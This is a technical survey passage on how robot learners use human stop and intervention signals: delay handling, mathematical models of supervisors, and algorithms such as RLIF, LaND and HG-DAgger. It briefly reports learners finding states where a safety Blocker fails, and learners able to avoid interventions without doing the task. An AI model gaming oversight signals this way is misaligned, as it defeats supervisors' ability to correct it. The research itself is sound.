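Here *cᵢ* is the credit of each recent action, and the learner adjusts its prediction for each action in proportion to that credit. This version can protect the harmless neighbours, which get a share of the blame every time in the aggregate version. Once the learner expects a strong objection to the fast approach, the weighted sum is already close to −1, so there is little error left to spread.

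Neither version can identify the cause from a single stop. The learner needs repeated stops in which the fast approach recurs while the actions around it change. If the arm always does the same thing just after speeding up, the learner keeps dividing the blame between the two actions.

### Feedback that never arrives

Sometimes people don't react at all. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested learners with a simulated observer whose feedback could arrive late or go missing. In some tests, the observer also stopped giving feedback permanently after 30 episodes. In one task, the learner had to get through an 8 × 8 maze. The observer approved of moves that brought the learner closer to the goal and disapproved of all others. In the other task, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination.

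DQN-TAMER trains two models separately. One is Ĥ, which predicts the observer's feedback, and the other is Q̂, which predicts the future reward from the task itself, such as points for reaching the goal. The learner chooses the action with the highest combined score:

α_q Q̂(*s*, *a*) + α_h Ĥ(*s*, *a*)

Both weights start at 1, but the learner multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step. After 10,000 steps α_h is about 0.37, so the observer mainly influences early exploration. The learner applies feedback to several recent actions to allow for delay. Missing feedback gives it no new example for Ĥ, which slows learning but doesn't count as approval. By contrast, a log that treats every silence as an example of acceptable behaviour would record a missed stop as approval.

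Without delay, simply adding the observer's feedback to the task reward helped the learner. With delay, the learner did about as well as one that received no feedback. DQN-TAMER was the most robust of the four methods. Deep TAMER, a version of TAMER that uses a neural network and learns from feedback alone, was the weakest when feedback was infrequent, and it stopped improving once the observer had left. Much of DQN-TAMER's robustness comes from the task reward, which is missing when engineers have only a stop button to learn from.

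### Labels on whole runs

A learner can also do without an assumed delay if the labels apply to whole runs. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a model on runs that have only a single label each, safe or unsafe. The model estimates the probability that a run is safe up to each step. A step's score is the ratio between two successive estimates:

score at step *t* = *P*(safe up to step *t*) / *P*(safe up to step *t* − 1)

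If the estimates after four steps are 0.98, 0.95, 0.38 and 0.37, the scores are 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.97. The scores multiply to 0.37, the estimate for the whole run. The third step gets most of the blame, even though the label didn't identify it.

The model finds that step by comparing runs. If runs with a fast approach are usually unsafe and similar runs without one are usually safe, the estimate should fall when the arm speeds up. The steps between the cause and the stop then score close to 1, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning they received more of the penalty than the cause did. An engineer could apply this to stops by labelling every stopped run unsafe. It would then no longer matter whether the supervisor took 8 steps to react or 20. But a stop also cuts the run short, so the model might learn that short runs are unsafe, which is true of the data but useless for controlling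 the arm.

The scores can't rise above 1, so the method assumes that nothing the system does later can make up for an unsafe action. Low and Kumar consider this reasonable for safety, where damage is often permanent. The assumption is less accurate for a supervisor who becomes alarmed when the arm speeds up and relaxes when it slows down again.

In Low and Kumar's experiments, a hidden rule counted a run as unsafe if the cost accumulated during the run exceeded a budget. The costs and the budget are hard to estimate directly because different combinations fit the labels equally well. For example, raising both the budget and a run's total cost by 1 leaves the estimated probability unchanged. Low and Kumar report that their method performed almost as well as one that knew the true rule. But a script produced the labels by applying that rule exactly, so the labels contained none of the false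 alarms or missed faults that a human supervisor would add.

### When the assumed delay is wrong

In the DQN-TAMER experiments, the observer's feedback arrived after 0, 1 or 2 steps with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, but the learner assumed that all three delays were equally likely. DQN-TAMER outperformed the other methods despite this error. This was a mild test because the true average delay was 0.8 steps and the assumed average was 1, a difference of 0.02 seconds at 10 steps a second.

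Pronovost and colleagues tested a much larger error. In their simulation, the supervisor's stop came a fixed number of steps after the fault, and the learners did not account for the delay. One learner used RLIF, an existing method that only tries to avoid interventions. The other used the researchers' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), which also penalizes the learner for straying from the policy it started with. The table gives the share of successful runs after training, with 95% confidence intervals.

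| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 |

The intervals for RLIF are so wide that the dip at 8 steps may be chance, but the collapse at 32 steps is clear. RIFT was almost unaffected, although it can't tell which step caused the stop. Its starting policy already contained useful information about the task, and the penalty for straying from that policy limited how far the learner could move when the wrong step was blamed. As with DQN-TAMER, the more robust method had a second source of information. RIFT would probably be less robust to delay if its starting policy were poor.

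The delay was also the same for every stop within a test, and the simulated supervisor never acted early. Human delays vary with urgency and distraction, so results with real supervisors may be worse.

An engineer could measure the delay instead of assuming it, by triggering harmless faults in the arm at known times and recording when the supervisor presses stop. But the supervisor would soon learn to expect these faults. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, so the measured delay would probably be shorter than the delay for an unplanned fault.

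## Mathematical models of the teacher

If a learner knew the supervisor's exact delay, it could find the moment in the log that led to a stop, but not the reason for stopping. To infer the reason, it needs a teacher model, a mathematical model of how the supervisor decides to stop the robot. Researchers have proposed several formulas, which make very different assumptions about the supervisor. The supervisor may see the robot's entire plan, have a rough idea of how sharply it can turn, or notice only that it has made no progress for a while.

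Teacher models have two uses. A learner can use one to infer what the supervisor wanted from a log of stops. An experimenter can also use one as a simulated supervisor and train robots for far longer than any volunteer would watch. If the model is wrong, the learner may draw the wrong lesson from real stops, and the experimenter may pick an algorithm that works only with the simulated supervisor.

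### A choice between possible runs

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a stop as a choice between two runs. If the supervisor switches the robot off, it stays where it is until time runs out. If they do nothing, it carries out the rest of its plan. Let *R*_halt and *R*_continue be the total rewards of the two runs. Then:

*P*(stop) = exp(β*R*_halt) / [exp(β*R*_halt) + exp(β*R*_continue)]

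The parameter β measures how reliably the supervisor picks the better run. At β = 0 the supervisor stops the robot half the time, whatever it does, and at a very high β they almost always choose the run with the higher reward. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person's choices come within a fixed distance of the best reward on average and are otherwise as random as possible. They also use it for other kinds of feedback, with more options in the sum.

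Suppose the mug arm plans four steps. The first three each bring the mug closer to the shelf and earn a reward of 1, and the fourth knocks over a lamp, for a reward of −5. A halted arm earns nothing more. After three steps, halting gives a total reward of 3 and continuing gives −2, so with β = 1 the supervisor stops the arm with a probability of 99%. Before the first step, halting gives 0 and continuing still gives −2, so the probability is already 88%. The model has no option for letting the arm run a little and stopping it later, so the simulated supervisor will probably stop it at the start, even though waiting would do no harm.

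Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, add that option. Their supervisor chooses one stopping time from all the possible ones:

*P*(stop after *t* steps) = exp(β*R*ₜ) / Σₖ exp(β*R*ₖ)

Here *R*ₜ is the reward the robot has collected after *t* steps, and the sum runs over every stopping time, including the end of the run. For the arm and the lamp, this gives:

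| Supervisor stops the arm | Total reward | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before it moves | 0 | 3% | 16% |
| after 1 step | 1 | 9% | 20% |
| after 2 steps | 2 | 24% | 24% |
| after 3 steps | 3 | 64% | 29% |
| never | −2 | 0.4% | 11% |

Now the most likely stop comes just before the lamp. The formula assumes that the supervisor can see the planned trajectory, which nobody watching a real arm can do. It also omits reaction time, so a press that is late because the supervisor's hand was slow counts as a poor choice and lowers the estimate of β.

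Many studies set β to 1. Ghosal and colleagues instead estimate it by asking people for feedback on tasks whose reward is known and finding the β that makes their choices most probable. They tested this in simulation with four known rewards and five pieces of feedback on each. A learner with the estimated β did about as well as one with the true value. When the simulated people were very noisy, it did much better than a learner that assumed β = 1.

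Overestimating β usually does more damage than underestimating it. If the supervisor slips and stops the arm after one step, the table gives that stop a probability of 9% under the true rewards at β = 1. At β = 5 the probability would be about 1 in 22,000, so a learner that assumed β = 5 would almost rule out the true rewards because of a single slip. A learner that assumes too low a β stays uncertain for longer. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side.

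In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) still use the two-option version to compare stops with demonstrations, corrections and comparisons between runs. They assume the supervisor never errs, so each stop implies one inequality, that halting was at least as good as continuing. In their example task, stops ruled out the fewest reward functions of the four kinds of feedback, whether feedback was limited to five items or unlimited.

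### Leaving a personal safe zone

A supervisor may not weigh up rewards at all. In the model of McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, the supervisor steps in when the robot leaves the region they consider safe. The region depends on what they believe the robot can do. Let *V*(*s*) be the closest the robot would come to an obstacle from state *s* if it avoided the obstacle as well as the supervisor thinks it can. They intervene when

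*V*(*s*) ≤ μ + *w*

The margin μ is extra distance that the supervisor wants to keep, and *w* is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Suppose the mug arm is moving at 20 cm/s and the supervisor believes it needs 10 cm to stop. With a margin of 5 cm, they intervene on average when the mug is 15 cm from the shelf. If the arm actually needs only 2 cm, the intervention is a false alarm. A better brake wouldn't prevent it, because the supervisor acts on the stopping distance they believe the arm needs.

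To fit the model, McPherson and colleagues list candidate beliefs about the robot. For each candidate, they compute *V* at every recorded intervention and use the mean and variance of these values as estimates of μ and σ². The fitted belief is the one that makes the recorded interventions most probable, and the calculation does not use the times when the supervisor did not intervene.

The researchers tested the model with 12 people and simulated vehicles that had a limited turning rate. Participants first drove a vehicle for a minute to learn how it handled. They then watched vehicles head for an obstacle and decided where to intervene, making 440 interventions in total. In 397 of these (90%), the vehicle could still have turned away safely by itself.

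In the last phase, participants supervised teams of vehicles among ten obstacles. Each vehicle had a 20% chance of overlooking an obstacle it approached, and the participant had to remove any obstacle that a vehicle seemed to have missed. Participants lost half as many points for a removal as for a crash. They made 12.54 needless removals per trial when the vehicles turned away at the last safe moment, 7.31 when the vehicles turned at the edge of the participant's own fitted zone, and 4.68 when the vehicles treated every obstacle as twice its real size.

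From the earlier interventions, the model predicted that the fitted zone would cut needless removals to 55% of the first figure and that the doubled obstacles would cut them to 29%. The observed values were 58% and 37%. These predictions are good for a model with so few parameters, especially since the data came from a different task. The 55% is less impressive than it looks, though, because the edge of the fitted zone lies at the average of the recorded interventions, so about half of them must fall on each side.

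It is also unclear whether fitting a zone to each person is worth the effort. Doubling the obstacles required no personal data, and the difference between the two cautious teams was not statistically significant. The researchers excluded people whose fitted zone was less cautious than the true one, so the study doesn't show how the model handles overconfident supervisors.

### Forecasting danger

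A safe zone has an edge, but concern can also build up gradually. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the supervisor looks ahead along the robot's likely path and adds up the danger, with distant danger counting for less:

*P*(stop | *s*) = 1 − exp(−α × expected sum of γ*ᵗ* × danger at step *t*)

Here, γ is the supervisor's discount factor, which can differ from the learner's. It determines how far ahead the supervisor looks, so this is the model to use for stops that come before anything has gone wrong. In a poster on the same work, *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback*, Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin (2023) call α the supervisor's "worriedness".

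Suppose the robot is certain to reach a hazard with a danger of 10 in *d* steps, and nothing else is dangerous. The sum then has one term, and with α = 1 and γ = 0.8 the probability of a stop is 1 − exp(−10 × 0.8*ᵈ*).

| Steps to the hazard | Discounted danger | *P*(stop) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 0.96 |

A supervisor with γ = 0.9 looks much further ahead and would already stop the robot with a probability of 0.70 at 20 steps.

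These probabilities are for a single step. In the learning procedure on the poster, the simulated supervisor makes a new decision at every step, so the overall chance of a stop grows quickly as the robot approaches. A robot that starts 20 steps from the hazard has about a 98% chance of being stopped before it gets within 10 steps, even though the probability of a stop at any one step on the way is never above 0.58. An engineer who logs decisions ten times a second therefore can't reuse a value of α that someone else fitted to one decision per second.

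The formula assumes that the supervisor knows where the hazards are and can predict the robot's behaviour. Poletti and colleagues allow the prediction to be wrong, since the policy in the formula can be the one the supervisor believes the robot follows. A supervisor who expects the mug arm to slow down near the shelf will predict little danger and let it continue. But the learner must then know what the supervisor expects. It must also learn the danger of each state from the same stops, and it is unclear whether the data can separate danger from worriedness. The calculation also uses the supervisor's silences as evidence of safety, under the name "safe-feedback".

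To find out whether people stop robots in this way, the researchers showed nine videos to 100 volunteers in an online survey. In each video, a simulated robot that had learned to reach a goal, but not to avoid hazards, moved around for 5,000 time steps and ran into at most one hazard. The volunteers said whether they would stop the robot and, if so, at which time step. Because they named a time instead of pressing a button, their answers don't include live reaction time. They also lost nothing by stopping the robot too early.

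The paper compares the volunteers' times with the model's for four of the videos, keeping α at 1 and trying four values of γ between 0.7 and 0.98. In three videos, the median human time was close to the model's time for at least one γ. In the fourth, none of the values fitted. This test is lenient because a match with any of the four values counts. Choosing a single γ on some videos and checking it on the others would have been more convincing. The survey suggests that when people stop is roughly compatible with looking ahead, but it hardly distinguishes this formula from others in which concern grows as the hazard gets closer.

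### Knowing a better action

Supervisors also step in when nothing dangerous is about to happen, just because they could do better. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, simulate this with a value gap. The supervisor compares the robot's action with the one they would take themselves:

*P*(intervention | *s*) = *q* if *Q*(*s*, own action) > *Q*(*s*, robot's action) + δ, and 1 − *q* otherwise

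*Q* is the value of an action, and δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the supervisor reacts. Luo and colleagues set *q* close to 1, for example at 0.95. At 0.95, the supervisor misses 5% of the bad actions and interrupts 5% of the acceptable ones, so a flawless run of 100 steps would still be interrupted five times on average.

The values come from a reference value function, which is separate from the supervisor's skill, so the model can represent a person who is clumsy with a joystick but can still see that the robot has chosen badly. The model assumes that the supervisor sees the robot's action in time to judge it. Luo and colleagues concede that the rule may not fully represent real people, so they also tested their learning method with a human operator on a real robot.

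Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, which includes the effort of intervening, drops the assumption that the supervisor sees the action first. Their supervisor compares their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

*P*(intervention | *s*, own action) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − effort)

The function Φ turns any number into a probability by giving the share of the area under a normal curve that lies below that number. Statisticians call this a probit rule. The full model also treats the supervisor's own action as uncertain, with better actions more likely, and averages over the possible actions.

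In the example of the robot moving towards a glass jar, suppose the supervisor's own action is worth 2, and they think the robot is equally likely to rush (worth 0) or slow down (worth 1.8). They therefore expect 0.9 from the robot. If intervening takes an effort of 1, they intervene with probability Φ(2 − 0.9 − 1) = Φ(0.1), or 54%. A supervisor who has learned that the robot always slows down expects 1.8 and intervenes with a probability of only 21%. The value-gap rule can't reproduce this difference, because the robot's actual action is the same in both cases.

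Korkmaz and Bıyık also treat silence as evidence. If the supervisor doesn't intervene, the learner can infer that the robot's expected action was good enough that intervening wasn't worth the effort, and adjust its policy accordingly. The researchers tested the model by having 10 people supervise a robot arm as it fitted an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants could intervene as often as they liked and did so about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network without this structure. It also did better than a rule that always predicted silence, though that is a weak baseline.

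The effort term is hard to interpret as a measure of effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it separately for each task, from 3 to 150, partly because values have a different scale in each task. In their simulations, they tuned it to keep interventions below 30%, so it controls the intervention rate. They did not measure how hard it was for people to intervene. They acknowledge two other weaknesses. The model assumes that people predict the robot accurately, although the formula doesn't require this. It also uses only the current state, whereas a person may wait for the robot to fail in some recoverable way before taking control.

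### Stalled progress

*Q-OIL* bases a formula on the finding that its eight participants reacted more to stalled progress than to single poor actions. The evidence comes from 24 runs with about 200,000 recorded transitions between steps. The researchers trained separate reference policies to estimate the value of each state and action. The ratio between the value of the robot's action and that of the best available action was almost the same whether or not the participant intervened. Progress over the preceding steps did differ between the two cases, for every participant and every task.

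The resulting model has two probabilities:

*P*(intervention) = *p*_stalled if *V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋ₖ) < δ, and *p*_other otherwise

*V* is the value of a state, so the difference is the progress made in the last *k* steps. The researchers tried every *k* from 1 to 32 and thresholds δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and chose one pair for all participants and tasks. They estimated the two probabilities from how often people intervened.

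They then compared the model with the value gap and with random guessing that predicted interventions at the same rate as people made them. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that people made, and recall is the share of real interventions the model predicted.

| Teacher model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Value gap | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Chance | 0.084 | 0.084 |

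The stalled-progress model scores highest on both measures, but its precision of 0.175 is low. Judging by the row for chance, people intervened at about 84 of every 1,000 moments tested. The model flags about 290 of those 1,000 moments, and people intervened at only 51 of the ones it flags. It misses the other 33 interventions.

This result is better than it sounds, because a robot may be stuck for 30 steps before the supervisor takes over, and every flag before the takeover counts as an error even though the model was right that the supervisor was losing patience. If each flag marks a stall, the figures also show that people intervened at 17.5% of the stalled moments and about 5% of the others. An intervention was then nearly four times as likely during a stall, but the stall didn't determine when it came.

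A more serious problem is that the participants may have been told when to intervene. According to the appendix, they did so when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress", but it is unclear whether this was their own habit or part of the instructions they received before the study. If the researchers told them to watch for insufficient progress, the main finding partly shows that people follow instructions, and supervisors given different instructions, such as to protect the objects on the table, might behave quite differently.

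The scores may also somewhat overstate how well the model predicts interventions. The researchers used held-out human data both to choose *k* and δ and to test predictions, but they don't state that these were two separate sets. They also don't say whether they tuned the value gap's threshold as carefully. Eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely are a small and unusual sample, as the researchers partly acknowledge. Even so, the study is more informative about when people intervene than the others in this section, because the researchers recorded takeovers as they happened and compared rival formulas on the same data.

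### How the simulated teacher changes the winner

The choice of formula affects which learning algorithm appears best. In a second experiment in *Q-OIL*, four people supervised six algorithms on two simulated tasks, in 48 runs. The algorithms included HG-DAgger, which imitates the human's corrections; HIL, which adds the corrections to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning; RLIF, which trains the robot to avoid interventions; and two versions of the paper's own method, which rewards the robot for following the human. The researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate, then repeated the experiment with three simulated teachers in place of the people.

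Of the three teachers, only the stalled-progress teacher produced exactly the same ranking as the people. HIL looked better with the teacher that intervened at random and worse with the value-gap teacher. The value-gap teacher favoured HG-DAgger, so an engineer who relied on it would have overrated imitation.

A perfect match in rank order is less informative with six algorithms than with sixty. If all orders were equally likely, it would happen by chance only once in 720 times. But with four participants, two neighbouring algorithms could easily swap places, which would lower the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. The match also covers just the order, so the success rates themselves could still be far off.

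The results of Luo and colleagues also depend on the teacher. On a task with a simulated walking robot, RLIF scored 104 on average with the value-gap teacher, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. HG-DAgger scored 37 with a teacher that intervened whenever the robot's action differed too much from the teacher's own. With teachers that intervened at random, both methods scored about 67. RLIF penalizes the step just before each intervention, so it needs interventions that coincide with bad actions, as the value-gap teacher's do. People who react to a stall intervene later, and in the *Q-OIL* experiment RLIF failed to learn within the available time. RLIF can still learn from a less precise teacher, though. With a human operator, Luo and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on a peg-insertion task.

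The most favourable test gives the learner the same formula that generates the stops. Poletti and colleagues did this in their learning experiment, as did Korkmaz and Bıyık in their simulations. Such a test can show that the mathematics works, but not what happens when the supervisor follows a different rule, as people normally do.

The quality of simulated corrections matters as much as their timing. In *Q-OIL*, imitation did nearly as well as the other methods when a flawless policy supplied the corrections, but fell behind as the corrections got worse. For their ranking test, the researchers used partly trained policies that succeeded about 50–70% of the time, similar to the human participants. A simulated teacher that intervened at realistic moments but then acted perfectly would again have made imitation look too good.

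### The models side by side

None of these formulas models a supervisor who has stopped watching. Those that allow for missed interventions treat them as random lapses of attention that occur independently at each step. The third column of the table omits the noise-free part of each model that the learner or experimenter must supply or estimate separately: a reward, danger or value function, or a prediction of the robot's behavior.

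| Model | Memory | Free parameters | Reading of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-option choice | none; looks ahead along the plan | β | the rest of the plan looked better than halting |
| Choice among stopping times | none; looks ahead along the plan | β | a later stop, or none, looked better |
| Personal safe zone | none | margin μ, noise σ, believed abilities of the robot | the robot is inside the zone; the fitting method ignores silences |
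| Forecast danger | none; looks ahead as far as γ allows | α, γ | little danger ahead; the learner stores it as safe |
| Value gap | none | δ, *q* | the robot's action is at most δ worse than the supervisor's own |
| Probit rule | none in the formula; the tests added the three previous states | effort, spread of the normal curve | the expected improvement was not worth the effort |
| Stalled progress | last *k* steps | *k*, δ, *p*_stalled, *p*_other | the robot has made enough progress recently |

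## Algorithms that learn from interventions

A log of interventions records when the supervisor stepped in, when they did not and, after a takeover, what they did. The simplest algorithms use only whether the supervisor intervened at each step, penalizing the steps where they did and leaving the rest unpenalized. Others draw conclusions from the absence of an intervention or learn from the supervisor's actions after a takeover. Each additional source of information requires another assumption about the supervisor, and some of these assumptions describe real people poorly.

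### Copying the decision to intervene

Engineers can use the record of a supervisor's interventions to train a replacement for the supervisor. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with Atari video games in *Trial without Error*. They slowed each game down so that a person could watch every frame and see the learner's next action before it happened. If the action would have caused a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, the researchers used the record to train a classifier, the Blocker, which then took over from the person while the game ran at full speed.

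The Blocker scores how likely the person would have been to block a proposed action in a given state. It blocks every action that scores above a threshold, which the researchers chose so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it blocked many harmless actions. The method assumes that the person recognizes every catastrophe and can still avert it at the last moment. The researchers chose catastrophes for which this was easy. In Pong, for example, the learner's paddle had to stay away from the bottom of the screen. Two of the researchers did the supervising.

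In Pong and Space Invaders, the learner played well without causing any catastrophes. The Pong Blocker also worked for other learners, including one previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe. A Pong learner that was penalized but never blocked mostly avoided the forbidden zone, but kept returning to it. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old lessons as it learns new ones. The learner had to repeat the mistake from time to time to relearn that it was bad.

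The method was less successful in Road Runner, where the character can die in many different ways. It reduced the death rate from 1 in 200 frames to 1 in 10,000, but the learner found situations in which the Blocker failed. This is a general risk, because a learner that improves reaches states the person never judged. More supervision would help, but Saunders and colleagues calculated that their method would need years of human time for other Atari games.

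Robotics researchers have recently taken up the idea again. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when to intervene, which correction to make and when to return control to the robot's policy. Unlike the Blocker, the agent keeps learning while the policy does. A person can still take over if both fail.

### Planning around predicted disengagements

A robot that can predict interventions can also choose a course that avoids them. In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) tested this with a small wheeled robot on sidewalks. A person walked behind it with a remote control and switched off its autonomy when it hit something, drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk and switched the autonomy on again, but the robot did not imitate this steering.

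LaND trains a neural network on camera images, steering commands and disengagements. The network receives the current image and a planned sequence of steering commands, and predicts the probability that the robot will be disengaged at each step of the plan. The robot compares many plans using the cost

Σ [predicted probability of disengagement + α × (planned heading − desired heading)²]

The robot carries out only the first command of the best-scoring plan and then plans again. The second term matters at junctions, where someone has to tell the robot which way to go. The experiments had no junctions, so the researchers set the term's weight, α, to 0.

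During training, the network learns that a disengaged robot stays disengaged for the rest of the plan. In an eight-step plan, a disengagement predicted with certainty at step 3 therefore adds 6 to the plan's penalty, while one at step 7 adds only 2. The robot will postpone a disengagement that it can't avoid, which gives it time to find a better plan. If the supervisor reacts late, the network can still connect the disengagement with a bad turn several steps earlier, because it takes the whole sequence of commands as input, provided that both fall within the length of one plan.

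The data covered 17.4 km and six hours, with 1,926 disengagements, or about one every 9 metres. Because most rows contained no disengagement, the researchers made sure half the training sequences ended in one. This helps the network learn the rare cases but probably also makes its predicted probabilities too high. That does little harm when the robot only compares plans, but it would matter to an engineer who wanted to know how often the robot would fail. In tests on sidewalks, LaND did better than an imitation method and an earlier reinforcement learning method.

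Kahn and colleagues argue that a robot that learns to avoid disengagements will also learn to perform its task, so nobody needs to specify the task. That is plausible here partly because the robot chose only its heading. If it could also have chosen to stand still, it could have avoided disengagements without performing the task.

### A penalty before each intervention

RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, needs no model that predicts interventions. It assigns each step a reward and leaves the rest to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm:

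reward = −1 for the step just before an intervention, and 0 for every other step

Discounting passes part of the penalty for an intervention back to earlier steps. If the person takes over, their actions go into the same data, and the learner can reuse them if they lead to fewer interventions, but it doesn't have to copy them. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a learner that imitated the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, whereas RLIF can learn to avoid getting so close.

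RLIF relies on the supervisor's judgement, which the value-gap model treats separately from their skill. Luo and colleagues derive a limit on how far the learner falls short of the best possible policy, assuming that training succeeds in minimizing interventions:

shortfall ≤ min(*V** − *V*_ref, *V** − *V*_person) + δε/(1 − γ)

*V** is the value of the best policy, *V*_person is the value of the person's own policy, and *V*_ref is the value of the reference policy the person uses to judge the robot. As in the teacher model, δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the person reacts. ε measures how often the learner's action differs from those of the person and the reference policy. For DAgger, an imitation method, the limit has the same form, except that *V** − *V*_person replaces the minimum.

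For example, let *V** be 90, *V*_ref 85 and *V*_person 50, with δ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99. The last term is then 10. RLIF is guaranteed to come within 15 of the best value, while DAgger is guaranteed only to come within 50, because RLIF can benefit from the person's good judgement even when their skill is poor.

The theorem is weaker than Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. It compares only the two methods' guarantees, and a method can do much better than its guarantee. RLIF's last term may also be larger, because its ε is the larger of two disagreement rates, while DAgger's is one specific rate of the two. For a robot arm with continuous movements, two policies almost never choose exactly the same action, so ε is close to 1 and the last term in the example grows from 10 to 50.

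The experiments with simulated supervisors separate judgement from skill more clearly. The table breaks down the results for the simulated walking robot by the supervisor's own score, where 100 is again the reference expert's score.

| Supervisor's own score | RLIF, value gap | RLIF, random | HG-DAgger, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| about 70 | 100 | 76 | 70 |
| about 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |

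With random interventions, both methods end up about as good as the supervisor. The timing contains no information, so they can learn only from the supervisor's actions. When interventions are based on the value gap, RLIF scores about 100 even when the supervisor scores 20. The extra knowledge comes from the value function used to time the interventions, which the researchers had trained on much better data. When they replaced it with one from a policy that scored only 10, RLIF's score with the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 34. RLIF therefore needs well-timed interventions, and its best results come from simulated supervisors whose judgement is far better than their control of the robot.

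Like LaND, RLIF can learn to avoid interventions without doing the task. The starting policy in RIFT, the method of Pronovost and colleagues, helps with this problem.

### Good and bad stretches

Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), a method by Spencer and colleagues, also learns from the absence of interventions. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, explain how it labels parts of a run as good or bad. Stretches without an intervention count as good because the supervisor was content to let the robot continue. A bad stretch begins shortly before the person takes over, to allow for reaction time, and ends shortly before they hand back control.

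Most of the takeover thus counts as bad. If the supervisor grabs the joystick when the mug is about to hit the shelf, the arm is still in a bad position for the first second or so, however well they steer, and the learner should avoid getting into that position.

EIL turns the two labels into constraints on the estimated value of each action. With a dividing line *B*, they look like this:

good stretch: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≥ *B*

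bad stretch: *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *B*

The first inequality requires only that an action was good enough, which is what silence usually means. The learner can still prefer another action with a higher value. But the inequality may be false if the supervisor was distracted, and EIL works well only if the supervisor intervenes consistently.

Schwager and colleagues did not expect that of ordinary drivers, so they borrowed only the idea that the bad stretch begins before the takeover. They applied it to a driving function that controls a car's speed but not its steering. Drivers often override such a function because they prefer a different speed, for example in a particular bend. The algorithm changes the speed only at that place on the route.

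When the driver presses a pedal, the algorithm extends the recorded intervention backwards by half its length, up to a limit of three seconds. If the driver accelerates between 100 and 140 metres along the route, the change begins at 80 metres. The algorithm adjusts the recorded speeds to avoid a sudden jump, then averages them with the function's original speeds and smooths the result. Averaging limits the effect of a driver's overreaction. If the function drove at 70 km/h and the driver went up to 80, the new speed is about 75. If the driver goes up to 80 again on the next trip, the speed rises to about 77.5. When the driver changes the set speed with the control lever instead, the algorithm adopts the new speed directly.

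Forty-three people tried the original and the adaptive function in a driving simulator, on a 4.5 km route. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5 with the adaptive function, and 40 participants rated its speeds higher. The share of driving time with an active intervention fell from 55% to 23%, partly because of how the researchers counted interventions. With the original function, a driver who always wanted to go 5 km/h faster had to enter this again on each trip, and all the time at the new speed counted as an intervention. The adaptive function stored the change, so driving at that speed no longer counted. This saved the driver effort, but it doesn't show that the algorithm inferred anything from the interventions.

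Everyone also drove with the original function first, so familiarity with the route may have contributed to the results. The algorithm learned even from accidental interventions, and some drivers found this irritating and hard to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest learning only from interventions that a driver repeats over several trips. This would filter out accidental ones, but the driver would have to correct the function more often before it changed.

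### Imitating the corrections

After a takeover, the log also contains the person's actions, and the most direct way to use them is imitation. When a learner imitates only recorded demonstrations, each small error takes it a little further from the situations in the recordings, which makes another error more likely. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the run's length.

DAgger reduces this growth to a linear one by collecting the expert's actions in states that the learner itself reaches. But the expert has to say what they would do without being fully in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that this can be unsafe, and that people are likely to give worse answers when the machine doesn't respond to them as they expect. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and then has control. The learner adds each state and human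 action from the takeover to its data and trains its policy to make those actions more probable, by minimizing

−log π(human action | *s*)

HG-DAgger also learns a safety threshold from the policy's uncertainty, which helps predict where the trained policy will perform badly. Kelly and colleagues found that HG-DAgger did better than both DAgger and plain imitation of demonstrations in simulated and real driving tests.

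The method ignores silences and assumes that corrections are close to the best possible actions. The supervisor's skill will usually limit a learner that relies on this assumption, as the HG-DAgger scores in the table suggest.

### How good real corrections are

*Q-OIL* provides figures from its study of eight supervisors. The researchers used their reference policies to estimate how many steps the robot would still need after an action, and divided this by the number it would need after the best action:

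steps to the goal after the chosen action / steps to the goal after the best action

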